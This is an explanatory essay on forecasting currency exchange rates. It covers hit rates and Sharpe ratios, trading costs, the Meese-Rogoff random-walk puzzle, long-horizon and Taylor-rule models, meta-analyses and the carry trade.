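Before trading costs, a 55% hit rate on 252 trading days a year gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.3 if the forecaster is equally accurate on large and small moves, and 2.0 if the expected return shifts by a constant amount in the forecast direction. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal, a trader who also bet more on larger forecasts would reach about 2.5. A 60% daily hit rate implies 2.5 to 4.0 even with bets of constant size. The same skill is worth much less if it can be used only once a month. A 55% hit rate then gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the invented claim of 58.3% gives roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

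Few currency traders have records like the daily figures. Nicolas Rabener, founder of the research firm FactorResearch, looked at two indices of currency hedge funds up to 2021. One had a Sharpe ratio of 2.2 over 22 years, but it let managers add their past returns when they joined, and those with poor returns had no reason to do so. The other index, which didn't allow this, had made nothing since it began in 2007.

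Another comparison is Deutsche Bank's currency returns index, which combined three rule-based strategies: the carry trade (borrowing in currencies with low interest rates to hold those with high ones), buying currencies that look cheap, and following recent trends. Euromoney's *Positive beta* reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.74 when the bank applied the index's rules to 30 years of past data. In its first three years of live trading, the index gained 3.6% in total, compared with an average of 3.9% a year since 1980.

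Some records are better. Lambert (2025) reports in *Currency Traders End Year on Strong Note* that the BarclayHedge index of currency traders gained 11.11% in 2024, its best year since 1997, and had lost money in only one year since 2006. By the end of June 2026 it was up just 0.53% for the year, according to The Full FX's *Currency Traders Up as CTAs Struggle in June*. Neither article gives a Sharpe ratio.

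Compared with these records, a 55% daily hit rate on a major currency pair would be exceptional. The invented claim is less extravagant, since its implied Sharpe ratio is close to the one in Deutsche Bank's back-test. But the bank needed three strategies to reach that ratio, while the invented network supposedly reached it with a single currency pair.

### Trading costs and the break-even hit rate

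These Sharpe ratios ignore the cost of trading. Let c be the cost of a round trip, meaning a purchase and the later sale. With equal skill on all moves, the trader makes money if (2p − 1) × E|r| is greater than c, which gives a break-even hit rate of

p = 1/2 + c ÷ (2 × E|r|)

If daily volatility (the standard deviation of daily returns) is 0.5% and a trade costs 1 basis point, the break-even hit rate is 51.3% for a trade that lasts a day. For a five-minute trade it is about 71%, assuming the volatility is spread evenly over 24 hours, because the average move shrinks to about 2.4 basis points while the cost stays the same.

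Melvin, Pan and Wikstrom (2020), in *Retaining Alpha*, measured actual trading costs on the main electronic platforms from January 2014 to March 2018. A trader who buys or sells a large amount at once uses up the best quotes and has to accept worse ones, so the cost per dollar traded rises with the size of the trade. For the US dollar against the Canadian dollar, a round trip cost 1.9 basis points for 1 million dollars, 3.5 for 10 million and 6.2 for 25 million. For the euro against the US dollar, the corresponding costs were 0.9, 1.6 and 2.6 basis points. The volatility of the Canadian pair was 7.9% a year, or about 0.5% a day.

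Here are the break-even hit rates that these costs imply for the US dollar against the Canadian dollar.

| Length of trade | Average move | $1 million | $10 million | $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 0.02% | 91% | impossible | impossible |
| One hour | 0.08% | 62% | 72% | 88% |
| One day | 0.40% | 52.4% | 54.4% | 57.8% |
| One month | 1.8% | 50.5% | 51.0% | 51.7% |

"Impossible" means that the cost exceeds the average move, so even a trader who was always right would lose money.

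A daily forecaster with a 55% hit rate gains an average of about 4 basis points per trade before costs. Costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 1.3 to about 0.65 when each trade is 1 million dollars, and to about 0.15 when each is 10 million. At 25 million the strategy loses money. Costs hardly affect the invented monthly claim, because its 58.3% hit rate is far above the break-even rate at any of these sizes. Doubts about it have to rest on other grounds, such as how easily chance produces 70 correct months out of 120.

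The table is somewhat pessimistic in three ways. It assumes that the trader closes the position at the end of every period, but a trader whose next forecast is the same can keep it. If the forecast changes half the time, the distance between the break-even rate and 50% halves, so the daily figure for 1 million dollars falls from 52.4% to 51.2%. A forecaster who does better on large moves can also break even with a lower hit rate. Finally, a patient trader can reduce trading costs by splitting a large order into small pieces, though the price may move in the meantime.

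But a big fund's trades can push the price against it. Filippou, Maurer and colleagues found in *Importance of transaction costs for asset allocation in foreign exchange markets* that costs based on quoted spreads are fairly small, but that this price impact makes many popular currency strategies unprofitable for large funds.

Costs may also have changed since 2018. The trading firm Virtu Financial's *FX Market Structure Monthly* (2025) reports that spreads widened in every major pair Virtu monitors in the turbulent April of 2025, and that 18 of its 23 pairs had wider spreads than a year earlier. BIS's *Non-visible trading and FX liquidity conditions in April 2025* (2025) describes spreads that month as rather resilient, given how much volatility had risen. Neither source gives a new figure for the cost of a Canadian dollar trade.

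Melvin and colleagues also tested how trading costs affect a complete strategy. Each day they ranked 18 currencies by their return over the previous 128 days, bought the top three and bet against the bottom three. After costs, the strategy returned 1.3% a year with individual trades of up to 1 million dollars, −0.9% with trades of up to 10 million and −4.5% with trades of up to 25 million. When they considered costs in choosing positions, all three portfolios made money, with a ratio of return to volatility between 0.32 and 0.39. Even these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose both the 128 days and the weight on costs using results from the same period.

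### Why profit and squared error can disagree

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-maximising companies pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by measures such as the root mean squared error. They measured the profits from using forecasts and found only a very weak relationship between those profits and the error measures.

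The scaling argument above helps to explain this. A trader who acts only on direction ignores the size of the forecast, so multiplying every forecast by ten would leave the trades and profit unchanged but greatly increase the squared error. A teaching example from The Economics Network compares two forecasts of the same series. The forecast with a mean squared error of 11 has no significant ability to predict direction, while the one with a mean squared error of about 44,600 has highly significant directional skill.

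In their 1995 follow-up, *Professional economic forecasts*, Leitch and Tanner judged forecasts by directional accuracy instead, because it had correlated strongly with profits in a study of interest rates. By that measure, professional forecasts of national output beat the cheaper alternatives.

That supports using the hit rate, but a high hit rate doesn't guarantee a profit either. The made-up model with four correct calls out of five would have lost 0.8% in total. A reader should therefore ask for the profit after costs as well as the hit rate and the R².

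In *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, the econometricians Clive Granger and Hashem Pesaran argued for linking the evaluation of a forecast more closely to the decision based on it. A company deciding whether to exchange its foreign earnings now or next month mostly needs to know the direction. A central bank that uses an exchange rate in its inflation forecast also needs to know the size of the change, so for the bank, overestimating the change is a mistake even when the direction is right.

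## Forecasting exchange rates from economic data since 1983

Governments kept the main exchange rates fixed for most of the three decades after the Second World War, so there was little to forecast. The major currencies began to float in March 1973, and within a few years economists had several models that explained the new rates from economic fundamentals. The models fitted the data used to estimate them reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff tested them on other data in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983) and found that none did better than a forecast of no change.

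### The models of the 1970s

The simplest theory of exchange rates is purchasing power parity, which holds that a rate moves to keep prices in two countries in line. If prices rise by 10% in Canada and stay the same in the United States, the US dollar should end up buying 10% more Canadian dollars. Monetary models add a theory of prices. More money raises them, and higher output lowers them, because people need more money for their transactions. Meese and Rogoff tested three models, all special cases of one equation:

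s = a₀ + a₁(m − m*) + a₂(y − y*) + a₃(r − r*) + a₄(π − π*) + a₅TB + a₆TB* + error

Here *s* is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, *m* the logarithm of the money supply, *y* the logarithm of real income, *r* the short-term interest rate, *π* the expected long-run inflation rate and *TB* the trade balance added up over time. Stars mark the foreign country's values. In theory, a₁ is 1 in all three models, so a 1% rise in the US money supply raises the dollar price of foreign currency by 1%.

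The Frenkel-Bilson model assumes that purchasing power parity always holds and leaves out expected inflation and the trade balance. The Dornbusch-Frankel model lets prices adjust slowly, so it includes expected inflation. The Hooper-Morton model includes every term in the equation.

### Meese and Rogoff's test

Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 for the US dollar against the German mark, the British pound and the Japanese yen, and for a trade-weighted average of the dollar's exchange rates. They estimated each model on data up to November 1976 and forecast the exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added a month of data, re-estimated the model and forecast again. They also tried a vector autoregression (which regresses each variable on past values of all of them), the forward rate, a random walk with drift, and six methods that use only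 the exchange rate's own past.

The monetary models need future values of money, income and interest rates to forecast the exchange rate. Meese and Rogoff used the actual values. To forecast the exchange rate for June 1980 from May, for example, they used the money supply, income and interest rates of June 1980, which nobody could have known in May. Errors in forecasting those variables therefore couldn't explain a failure. Meese and Rogoff were testing whether the fitted relationships still held on new data, which is an easier test than forecasting.

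In the main results, none of the monetary models had a smaller root mean squared error than the no-change forecast at any horizon. The table below comes from a variant in which Meese and Rogoff replaced money and income with price levels, because the usual relationship between money, income and prices had broken down in the United States. Each ratio is the model's root mean squared error divided by the no-change forecast's, so a ratio above 1 means the model did worse.

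| Dollar against | Horizon | No-change error | Frenkel-Bilson ratio | Dornbusch-Frankel ratio | Hooper-Morton ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 month | 3.17% | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| Mark | 12 months | 12.98% | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| Yen | 1 month | 3.70% | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Yen | 12 months | 18.31% | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Pound | 1 month | 2.56% | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Pound | 12 months | 9.96% | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.48 |
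| Trade-weighted average | 1 month | 1.99% | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| Trade-weighted average | 12 months | 8.65% | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

A ratio of 1.19 corresponds to an out-of-sample R² of −42%. The no-change forecast was also inaccurate, missing the yen by 18% over a year.

Meese and Rogoff tried many variations, and a few did slightly better than the no-change forecast, which is what luck would produce with so many attempts. When they used past inflation to measure expected inflation, the Hooper-Morton model's error was 0.05 percentage points lower than the no-change forecast's for the mark at one month, and about 2 points lower for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months. Averaging the forecasts of two models sometimes helped too, but no pair worked for more than one exchange rate.

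The test period was less than five years long, so it contains only four separate twelve-month periods. Because the no-change forecast had the smallest error almost every time, Meese and Rogoff concluded that the models were not significantly better than it. They did not claim that it was significantly better than the models.

### Why the models failed

With so little data, the models might have been right but badly estimated. Meese and Rogoff checked this in a companion paper, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), by taking the coefficients from theory and from earlier research on the demand for money, and estimating only the constant. They tried a wide range of values for each coefficient, and no combination beat the no-change forecast at horizons under twelve months, so estimation error was probably not the main problem.

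They also considered whether the relationships had shifted after the two oil shocks of the 1970s, and whether the theories behind the equation were wrong. Purchasing power parity clearly did not hold from month to month, and the demand for money had become unpredictable. They could not identify one main cause.

The companion paper also found that money, output, interest rates and trade mattered more over years than over months, which was a reason to test longer forecasts. Meese and Rogoff used a vector autoregression to work out which surprises caused its forecast errors. For the mark, surprises in the exchange rate itself accounted for 79% to 94% of the error variance one month ahead, depending on the order in which the variables entered, but only 48% to 60% three years ahead. The models with imposed coefficients also did better at long horizons, and Rogoff later wrote that beyond two years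 they appeared to beat the random walk over a wide range of coefficient values.

### Long horizons

This pattern makes economic sense. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, puts the half-life of deviations from purchasing power parity, the time in which half of a deviation disappears, at two to four years. Suppose that the US dollar is 10% too expensive against the Canadian dollar, that the half-life is three years, and that the exchange rate does all the adjusting. The US dollar would then be expected to fall about 0.19% in the first month and 5% over three years. At the volatility of 7.9% a year that Melvin and colleagues measured for this pair, a typical move is about 2.3% over one month and 14% over three years. Somebody who knew all this would predict the direction correctly about 53% of the time for one month and about 64% for three years.

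In 1995 the American economist Nelson Mark published the best-known evidence for this. Wang and Wu (2012) include it among the attempts to overturn Meese and Rogoff's finding. Mark used quarterly data from 1973 to 1991 for the US dollar against the Canadian dollar, the mark, the yen and the Swiss franc. He first calculated a fundamental value for each rate from relative money supplies and relative output, and then regressed the change in the rate over the following quarters on the gap between this value and the current rate:

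sₜ₊ₕ − sₜ = α + β × (fundamental valueₜ − sₜ) + error

β and R² rose as the horizon *h* lengthened to several years, and the out-of-sample forecasts generally beat the random walk without drift at the longer horizons.

One statistical difficulty with regressions like Mark's is that they rely on few separate periods, as do long-run regressions on share returns. Eighteen years of data contain fewer than five separate four-year periods, and the regression has more observations than that only because the periods overlap.

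The other difficulty is that a slow-moving predictor can seem to forecast a pure random walk. In any finite stretch of a random walk, every value after the highest point is lower than it, and every value after the lowest point is higher. A regression of later changes on the current level therefore tends to show high values being followed by falls, though nobody could have known at the time that a high value was the highest. The effect grows with the horizon. Mark's predictor contains the current exchange rate, so it has the same problem.

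Researchers deal with this by simulation. They generate thousands of artificial histories in which the exchange rate is unpredictable, run the same regression on each, and count how often the result is as strong as the real one. Economists call this a bootstrap when the artificial histories reuse changes drawn at random from the real data. Mark had used a bootstrap, but the result depends on what the researcher assumes about the fundamentals in the artificial histories. Lutz Kilian repeated the exercise in 1999 with a different bootstrap method and still found some predictability, but no sign that it increased with the horizon, which had been Mark's main point. Jeremy Berkowitz and Lorenzo Giorgianni objected in 2001 that Mark's simulations assumed a stable long-run link between the exchange rate and its fundamentals.

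Kilian and Taylor (2003), in *Why is it difficult to beat the random walk forecast of exchange rates?*, found strong evidence of predictability two to three years ahead, but not over shorter periods. They used a model in which an exchange rate close to purchasing power parity moves almost like a random walk, but tends to return to parity more strongly the further it strays.

### Simulated random walks with an R² of 0.7

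Engel and Wu (2023) give the most thorough recent warning about long-horizon forecasts in *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century*. Other researchers had reported that measures of global financial risk forecast the dollar one to five years ahead. Engel and Wu compared twelve such measures with the simplest predictor they could find, the current level of the exchange rate. They used data on nine currencies against the US dollar from January 1999 to March 2020.

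The level did better than any of the risk measures at horizons of one year or more. For the average of the nine currencies, it explained 76% of the variation in the change over the next five years, a result that was highly significant by standard tests. Engel and Wu generated 5,000 random walks of the same length, with monthly changes drawn from the real data, and ran the same regressions on them. The table shows their results for the Canadian dollar and the euro. The columns headed "random walks" give the share of random walks that did at least as well as the real data.

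| Currency | Horizon | In-sample R² | Random walks with as high an R² | Random walks with as good an out-of-sample result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian dollar | 1 month | 0.6% | 51% | 50% |
| Canadian dollar | 1 year | 11% | 50% | 29% |
| Canadian dollar | 3 years | 40% | 37% | 24% |
| Canadian dollar | 5 years | 73% | 11% | 47% |
| Euro | 1 month | 0.5% | 52% | 43% |
| Euro | 1 year | 13% | 41% | 5% |
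| Euro | 3 years | 52% | 18% | 25% |
| Euro | 5 years | 78% | 7% | 3% |

More than a third of the random walks matched the R² of 40% found for the Canadian dollar over three years. The five-year out-of-sample result for the Canadian dollar passed the standard Clark-West test (which checks whether a model adds anything to a simpler one) at the 1% level, but so did nearly half of the random walks. So out-of-sample testing does not by itself protect against this bias. Only the euro at five years gave fairly consistent evidence of predictability.

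Engel and Wu also simulated the risk measures, using a general method for all of them. None of the measures significantly predicted the average exchange rate out of sample at one month, one year or five years ahead. At three years, three variables were significant at the 5% level, but this evidence weakened when they looked at the currencies one at a time.

Engel and Wu's simulations do not prove that exchange rates are random walks, because twenty-one years of data contain only four separate five-year periods, and a test on so few would often miss real predictability. They say they came close to rejecting the random walk in many cases and were not trying to refute any particular study. Still, anyone who reports success over several years needs to show that simulated random walks rarely do as well.

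### Why a correct model may not forecast

In 2005 Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed that economists should not have expected much from short-term forecasts in the first place, even from a true model. An exchange rate is the price of an asset, so what people will pay today depends partly on what they expect it to be worth tomorrow:

sₜ = (1 − b) × fₜ + b × Eₜ[sₜ₊₁]

Here *f* stands for all the fundamentals combined, and *b* is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the future. The same equation holds next period, so one can substitute it for sₜ₊₁, and then do the same for every later period. The exchange rate becomes a discounted sum of expected fundamentals:

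sₜ = (1 − b) × (fₜ + b × Eₜ[fₜ₊₁] + b² × Eₜ[fₜ₊₂] + …)

Rearranging the sum expresses it in terms of growth in the fundamentals, Δf:

sₜ = fₜ + b × Eₜ[Δfₜ₊₁] + b² × Eₜ[Δfₜ₊₂] + …

Now suppose that growth in the fundamentals is itself predictable, with a share φ of this period's growth carrying over into the next:

Δfₜ₊₁ = φ × Δfₜ + εₜ₊₁

where ε is a surprise. Expected growth is then φ × Δfₜ next period, φ² × Δfₜ the period after, and so on. Adding up the series gives

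sₜ = fₜ + [bφ ÷ (1 − bφ)] × Δfₜ

Subtracting this from the same expression for the next period, and replacing Δfₜ₊₁ with φ × Δfₜ + εₜ₊₁, gives the change in the exchange rate:

sₜ₊₁ − sₜ = [φ(1 − b) ÷ (1 − bφ)] × Δfₜ + [1 ÷ (1 − bφ)] × εₜ₊₁

Only the term with Δfₜ is predictable. As *b* gets close to 1, its coefficient shrinks toward zero, and the exchange rate becomes almost a random walk.

Suppose that *b* = 0.95, φ = 0.5 and the fundamentals unexpectedly grow by 1%. Traders know that the fundamentals will end up 2% higher. The exchange rate rises by 1.90% immediately, by 0.05% the next period, and by another 0.05% in total after that. A forecaster who spots the growth in the fundamentals after it has happened can predict only the last 0.10% of the exchange rate's rise, although half of the growth in the fundamentals is still to come.

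The best possible R² follows from comparing the variances of the two terms:

R² = k ÷ (1 + k), where k = φ²(1 − b)² ÷ (1 − φ²)

With these values it is about 0.08%. If the surprises are normally distributed, the formula from the previous section then gives a hit rate of about 51%. The table shows other combinations.

| Discount factor *b* | R² if φ = 0.5 | Hit rate if φ = 0.5 | R² if φ = 0.9 | Hit rate if φ = 0.9 |
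|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.7% | 58.9% | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.33% | 51.8% | 4.1% | 56.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.08% | 50.9% | 1.1% | 53.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.003% | 50.2% | 0.04% | 50.7% |

All these figures assume a forecaster who has the true model, the exact coefficients and up-to-date data. With φ = 0.5, even that forecaster would reach the invented claim's 58.3% only if the monthly discount factor were about 0.54. Rogoff cites his work with Maurice Obstfeld, which puts the discount factor near 1 for plausible interest rates and money demand, and closer to 1 for shorter periods. Rediscovering the standard fundamentals is therefore unlikely to explain a network's monthly hit rate of 58.3%.

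Rogoff accepts that Engel and West may have explained why fundamentals forecast exchange rates so poorly. But their argument can't account for the 1983 result, because Meese and Rogoff's models were given the actual future values of the fundamentals. In the last equation, anyone who knows next period's fundamentals knows the surprise, and so knows how the exchange rate will move. The models should therefore have done well. Rogoff concludes that they must have fit badly because of unstable coefficients, missing variables or some similar fault. One candidate is the risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding a riskier currency. With a discount factor near 1, a small but lasting change in this premium can move the exchange rate a lot.

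Engel and West's theory also implies that exchange rates should help forecast fundamentals, since traders act on what they expect fundamentals to be. Rogoff calls this a very constructive result, but wonders why, if the link is strong, it doesn't show up more clearly when models use the later values of the fundamentals.

He names one major exception to the failure of fundamentals, the "commodity currencies" of Australia, New Zealand and Canada. In 2003, Yu-chin Chen and Rogoff linked these countries' exchange rates to the world prices of the commodities they export, even out-of-sample. This is relevant to the US dollar against the Canadian dollar, but it is again a matter of fit, because this month's commodity prices help to explain this month's exchange rate. A forecaster would need next month's commodity prices, which are also hard to predict because commodities trade in liquid markets.

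### Taylor rules

The models of the 1970s relied on the money supply, but central banks now mostly set a short-term interest rate. Economists describe how they do it with a Taylor rule, of which the best-known version is

interest rate = 2% + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%) + 0.5 × output gap

Taylor-rule models forecast the exchange rate from the differences between two countries' inflation rates and output gaps, often together with last period's interest rates. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. Under the Taylor rule, if inflation is one percentage point higher in the United States than in Canada and nothing else differs, the American interest rate should be 1.5 points higher.

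Higher inflation weakens a currency in the older models, but in a Taylor-rule model it can strengthen the currency, because traders may expect the central bank to raise interest rates. Engel, Mark and West (2007), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, argue that the change in expected policy may matter more than any direct effect of the fundamentals. Rogoff agrees that currencies react to interest-rate announcements roughly as the models predict, but says other influences seem to outweigh the effect over periods of one month to one year.

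The strongest claim for these models came from Tanya Molodtsova and David Papell in 2009, who reported short-term predictability for 11 of 12 currencies against the US dollar. In her own tests, Rossi found that only Taylor-rule models had consistently significant out-of-sample success at short horizons. Much of this evidence uses the Clark-West test, which adjusts for the error from estimating a model's coefficients. Rogoff points out that a model can therefore pass the test even when its errors are larger than those of the no-change forecast. Such a result suggests that the fundamentals contain some information, but does not show that anyone could use the model to forecast better.

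Engel and Wu were more optimistic in their 2024 paper, *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*. They fitted a model with real interest rates, expected inflation, the American trade balance and measures of global risk and demand for liquid dollar assets. The model fits the dollar's movements poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s, then increasingly well, and very well in this century. They attribute the improvement to better monetary policy, because traders' beliefs alone can move a currency less when central banks commit credibly to low inflation.

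The 2024 model explains exchange rates using variables from the same period, so it doesn't contradict their 2023 results. The result does suggest that economists understand exchange rates better than the forecasting record implies. Engel, Mark and West had already argued that out-of-sample success is too harsh a test of whether a theory is true.

They also pointed out a trap. Suppose that the exchange rate equals a fundamental *x* plus an error *u*. It is equally true that

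s = ⅔ × s + ⅓ × (x + u)

A researcher who treats *s* on the right-hand side as a known variable reduces the error from *u* to *u*/3 without learning anything. Rogoff replied that most studies avoid this mistake. A less obvious version of the mistake replaces *s* with the forward rate, which is almost the same number.

### Judging models by direction

Imad Moosa and Kelly Burns think the puzzle arises largely from how economists measure success. In their book *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, they criticise Meese and Rogoff for not saying that their conclusion depends on judging forecasts by the size of their errors. In *The unbeatable random walk in exchange rate forecasting* (2014) and related papers, they argue that a standard monetary model beats the random walk if one judges it by whether it predicts the direction of change or makes a profit.

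Judging exchange-rate models by direction is reasonable, because a model with a large squared error can still predict direction well. But the no-change forecast doesn't predict a direction, so a model's hit rate has to be compared with that of a coin toss or another rule the researcher chooses.

In *Exchange rate prediction redux* (2019), Cheung, Chinn and colleagues tested how well eight models, including the Taylor rule and purchasing power parity, forecast the direction of the US dollar against the Canadian dollar, the pound, the yen, the Swiss franc and the euro. They used quarterly data from 1973 to 2014, forecast one, four and twenty quarters ahead, and repeated the exercise for three test periods. They estimated most models in two forms. One relates changes in the exchange rate to changes in economic fundamentals. The other, an error-correction model, also lets the rate move back towards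 the level that the fundamentals imply.

Measured by mean squared error, no model consistently beat the random walk at short horizons. At long horizons, the models beat it significantly in 16% of cases, compared with the roughly 10% that a test at the 10% level would produce by chance. The error-correction form of purchasing power parity beat the random walk in 21 of 26 cases at horizons of one and five years.

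The results for direction were stronger:

| Model | Cases in which the model beat the random walk on direction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All models together | | 29% |
| Behavioural equilibrium model, in changes | 23 of 33 | 70% |
| Purchasing power parity, error-correction form | 21 of 39 | 54% |

The behavioural equilibrium model combines several influences on a currency's value, such as productivity and a country's net foreign assets. The 70% means that the model predicted direction significantly better than chance in 23 of 33 combinations of currency, horizon and test period, not that it called the direction correctly 70% of the time.

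The 33 cases also overlap. Each model is tested on the same currencies at several horizons and over test periods that share many quarters, so 23 successes are much less convincing than they would be in 33 independent trials. The best model and specification varied with the currency and the period, so a forecaster could not have known in advance which to use.

Cheung and colleagues gave the models the actual later values of the fundamentals, as Meese and Rogoff had done. They explain that they wanted to find the model with the most empirical content, and would have designed the exercise differently if they had wanted the best forecaster. So their counts support Moosa and Burns's view that the choice of measure matters, but don't show that anyone could have predicted the direction in advance.

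### Forty years of results

Rossi concludes in her survey that whether exchange rates are predictable depends most on the choice of predictor. Traditional fundamentals such as prices, money and output are poor predictors, and researchers agree that purchasing power parity and monetary models fail over periods shorter than two or three years. Taylor-rule variables do better, and so do a country's net foreign assets (what its residents own abroad minus what foreigners own there). Simple linear models with few coefficients work best.

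Removing trends from the data or adjusting them for the seasons can also make a forecasting method appear to succeed or fail. Using today's revised figures instead of those available at the time affects the results for some predictors, notably the money supply. Rossi found no predictor, model or test that worked for all countries and periods. Those that did work usually did so for only a few countries and a short time.

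For *Exchange rate predictability: Fact or fiction?* (2024), Jackson and Magkonis collected 8,413 forecast errors from published studies, starting with the papers in Rossi's survey. Each was a ratio of a model's root mean squared error to the random walk's, as in the table of Meese and Rogoff's results. The average ratio was 1.042, so the models' errors were typically about 4% larger than the random walk's. The standard deviation was 0.231, so many individual studies could still have reported beating the random walk.

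They then estimated how each feature of a study affected the ratio, using a method that averages over thousands of possible combinations of features.

| Feature of the study | Approximate effect on the error ratio |
|---|---|
| Purchasing power parity model | 7% lower |
| Model based on real interest rates | 9% higher |
| Taylor-rule model | no reliable effect |
| Non-linear method | 5% higher |
| Large structural model | 6% higher |
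| Several countries' data combined | 3% lower |
| Daily or weekly data | 9% lower |
| Each extra year of forecast horizon | about 2% lower |

The effects in the table are relative to a simple linear monetary model on monthly data, so the most reliable way to reduce the error was to use a simple linear model of purchasing power parity with a long horizon. This agrees with Cheung and colleagues. The Taylor rule did not stand out, in contrast to Rossi's findings. These findings are compatible because Rossi looked at whether a model passed a statistical test, while Jackson and Magkonis looked at the size of its errors. The benefit of daily and weekly data is doubtful, because those forecasts made up only 2.4% of the collection and the effect stopped being significant when Jackson and Magkonis allowed for similarities between forecasts from the same paper.

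Non-linear methods did worse on average than linear ones. The studies mostly used older techniques, such as models that switch between two regimes, so they don't show how well modern neural networks perform. But flexibility alone has not been an advantage in forecasting exchange rates.

Jackson and Magkonis also found that studies in the most prestigious journals reported errors about 3% lower than other studies did, which they interpret as publication bias. If journals prefer successes, the true average is worse than 1.042. They left out papers that reported only direction of change, so their average can't show whether the models in those papers predicted direction often enough to be useful. Reported errors did not depend on the period a study forecast or on whether it appeared before or after Rossi's survey.

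## Forecasting exchange rates from interest rates, past prices and order flow

Currency traders watch interest rates, recent prices and customers' orders, all of which change daily. They rarely base a trade on the money supply or national output. The daily predictors give the best evidence that the direction of an exchange rate is partly predictable, although much of the money traders have made from them did not come from predicting the direction correctly.

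### Uncovered interest parity

Uncovered interest parity is the theory that investors expect a currency with a higher interest rate to lose enough value to cancel the extra interest. Rossi traces it to the American economist Irving Fisher in 1896. Suppose again that one-year interest rates are 4% in the United States and 3% in Canada, and that a US dollar costs 1.3600 Canadian dollars. An investor who keeps 1,000 Canadian dollars at home has 1,030 after a year. The same money buys 735.29 US dollars, which grow to 764.71. The two investments are worth the same if a US dollar then costs 1030 ÷ 764.71, or 1.3469, Canadian dollars. If investors care only about expected returns, they will move money between the countries until they expect that rate, a fall of about 1% in the US dollar.

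That equals the forward rate from the earlier example. Traders can lock in that rate today, but not next year's spot rate, so uncovered parity depends on what investors expect and how they feel about risk.

Even if the theory were exactly right, it would hardly help anyone predict the direction of this pair. The expected fall is 0.08% a month and the standard deviation of monthly returns is about 2.3%, so always predicting a fall would be right about 51.4% of the time.

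In 1984 Fama tested the theory with a regression that economists still use:

sₜ₊₁ − sₜ = α + β × (fₜ − sₜ) + error

Here *s* is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency and *f* is the logarithm of its forward price. The difference *f* − *s* is roughly the American interest rate minus the foreign one. Parity requires α to be 0 and β to be 1, while a random walk without drift has a β of 0. Fama studied nine currencies from 1973 to 1982 and found a negative β for each. In 1990 Kenneth Froot and Richard Thaler reported that the average of 75 published estimates was −0.88.

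Suppose a foreign interest rate is 4 percentage points above the American one. With a β of 1, the foreign currency should fall by 4% over the year. With a β of 0 it should stay where it is, and with a β of −0.88 it should rise by about 3.5%. So high-interest currencies tended to rise, although parity implies that they should fall.

A stable negative β could be used to forecast direction, with a monthly hit rate of about 54% in this example if the standard deviation of monthly returns is 3%. But β has not been stable. Matthieu Bussière, Menzie Chinn and colleagues re-ran the regression for eight currencies against the dollar with data up to February 2021. After the 2008 financial crisis, β was large and positive, so high-interest currencies tended to fall, often by more than the interest gap. Forecasts based on the old pattern would have tended to get the direction wrong. Parity itself has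 also forecast poorly in out-of-sample tests. According to Rossi, it forecasts better than the random walk for some countries at long horizons, but not significantly, and the results at short horizons are only slightly more positive.

### The carry trade

A carry trader, who borrows in a low-interest currency and lends in a high-interest one, can profit without any skill at forecasting the spot rate. Suppose the trader borrows at 1% and lends at 5%, and the exchange rate is a random walk without drift whose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 3%. The high-interest currency falls in half of all months, but the trader still earns 4% a year on average, or 0.33% a month, with an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. The trader makes money in about 54% of months because the interest covers small falls in the currency. The share of profitable months in a paper may therefore reflect interest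 income, and it is not a hit rate for the spot rate.

One explanation for these profits is that they reward investors for the risk of a crash. High-interest currencies tend to fall suddenly and together, often in a crisis when investors are already losing money elsewhere. Studies from 2011 and 2012 support this view, finding that a currency's sensitivity to the carry trade, or to jumps in the volatility of the whole currency market, accounts for much of the difference in returns between high-interest and low-interest currencies. *Can Currency-Based Risk Factors Help Forecast Exchange Rates?* (Ahmed, Liu and Valente, 2014) builds on these studies.

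Between the start of 2022 and early July 2024, for example, the US dollar rose from about 115 yen to about 162. American short-term interest rates climbed to more than 5 percentage points above Japanese ones, so people who had borrowed yen to hold dollars gained from both the dollar's rise and the difference in interest rates. On 5 August 2024 the dollar briefly fell to about 142 yen. That loss of about 13% in a month equalled more than two years of gains from the interest difference.

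The other explanation is that investors make systematic mistakes about exchange rates, perhaps because they respond too slowly when interest rates change. *Rationality and Forecasting Accuracy of Exchange Rate Expectations*, a study of professional forecasts, points out that parity can fail either because investors require a reward for risk or because their expectations are wrong, so Fama's regression can't settle the matter. Surveys of what forecasters expect help to separate the two. Bussière and colleagues found that parity fits these expectations much better than it fits the actual changes in exchange rates, which suggests that mistakes are part of the explanation. But the people who answer surveys may not be the ones who trade. Investors may also rightly fear a crash that doesn't occur in the years studied, and their fear would then look like a mistake in the data.

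Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the factors that explain carry returns can also forecast exchange rates. They used monthly data for 16 currencies against the US dollar from 1983 to 2013, and three factors:

- the average return from borrowing dollars to hold all the other currencies
- the return on the fifth of currencies with the highest interest rates minus the return on the fifth with the lowest
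- the change in the volatility of the currency market

The factors describe returns in the same month, so a forecaster has to predict next month's factors first. Ahmed and colleagues did this with either the factors' past averages or a regression on the current interest gap. They used these predictions in 13 versions of the model to make forecasts one month ahead from 1991 to 2013.

The models mostly failed to beat a random walk with drift. Some beat it for a few currencies, but after a correction for the number of models tried, only isolated cases such as the Taiwanese dollar remained. The conclusion was the same at longer horizons of one and two years.

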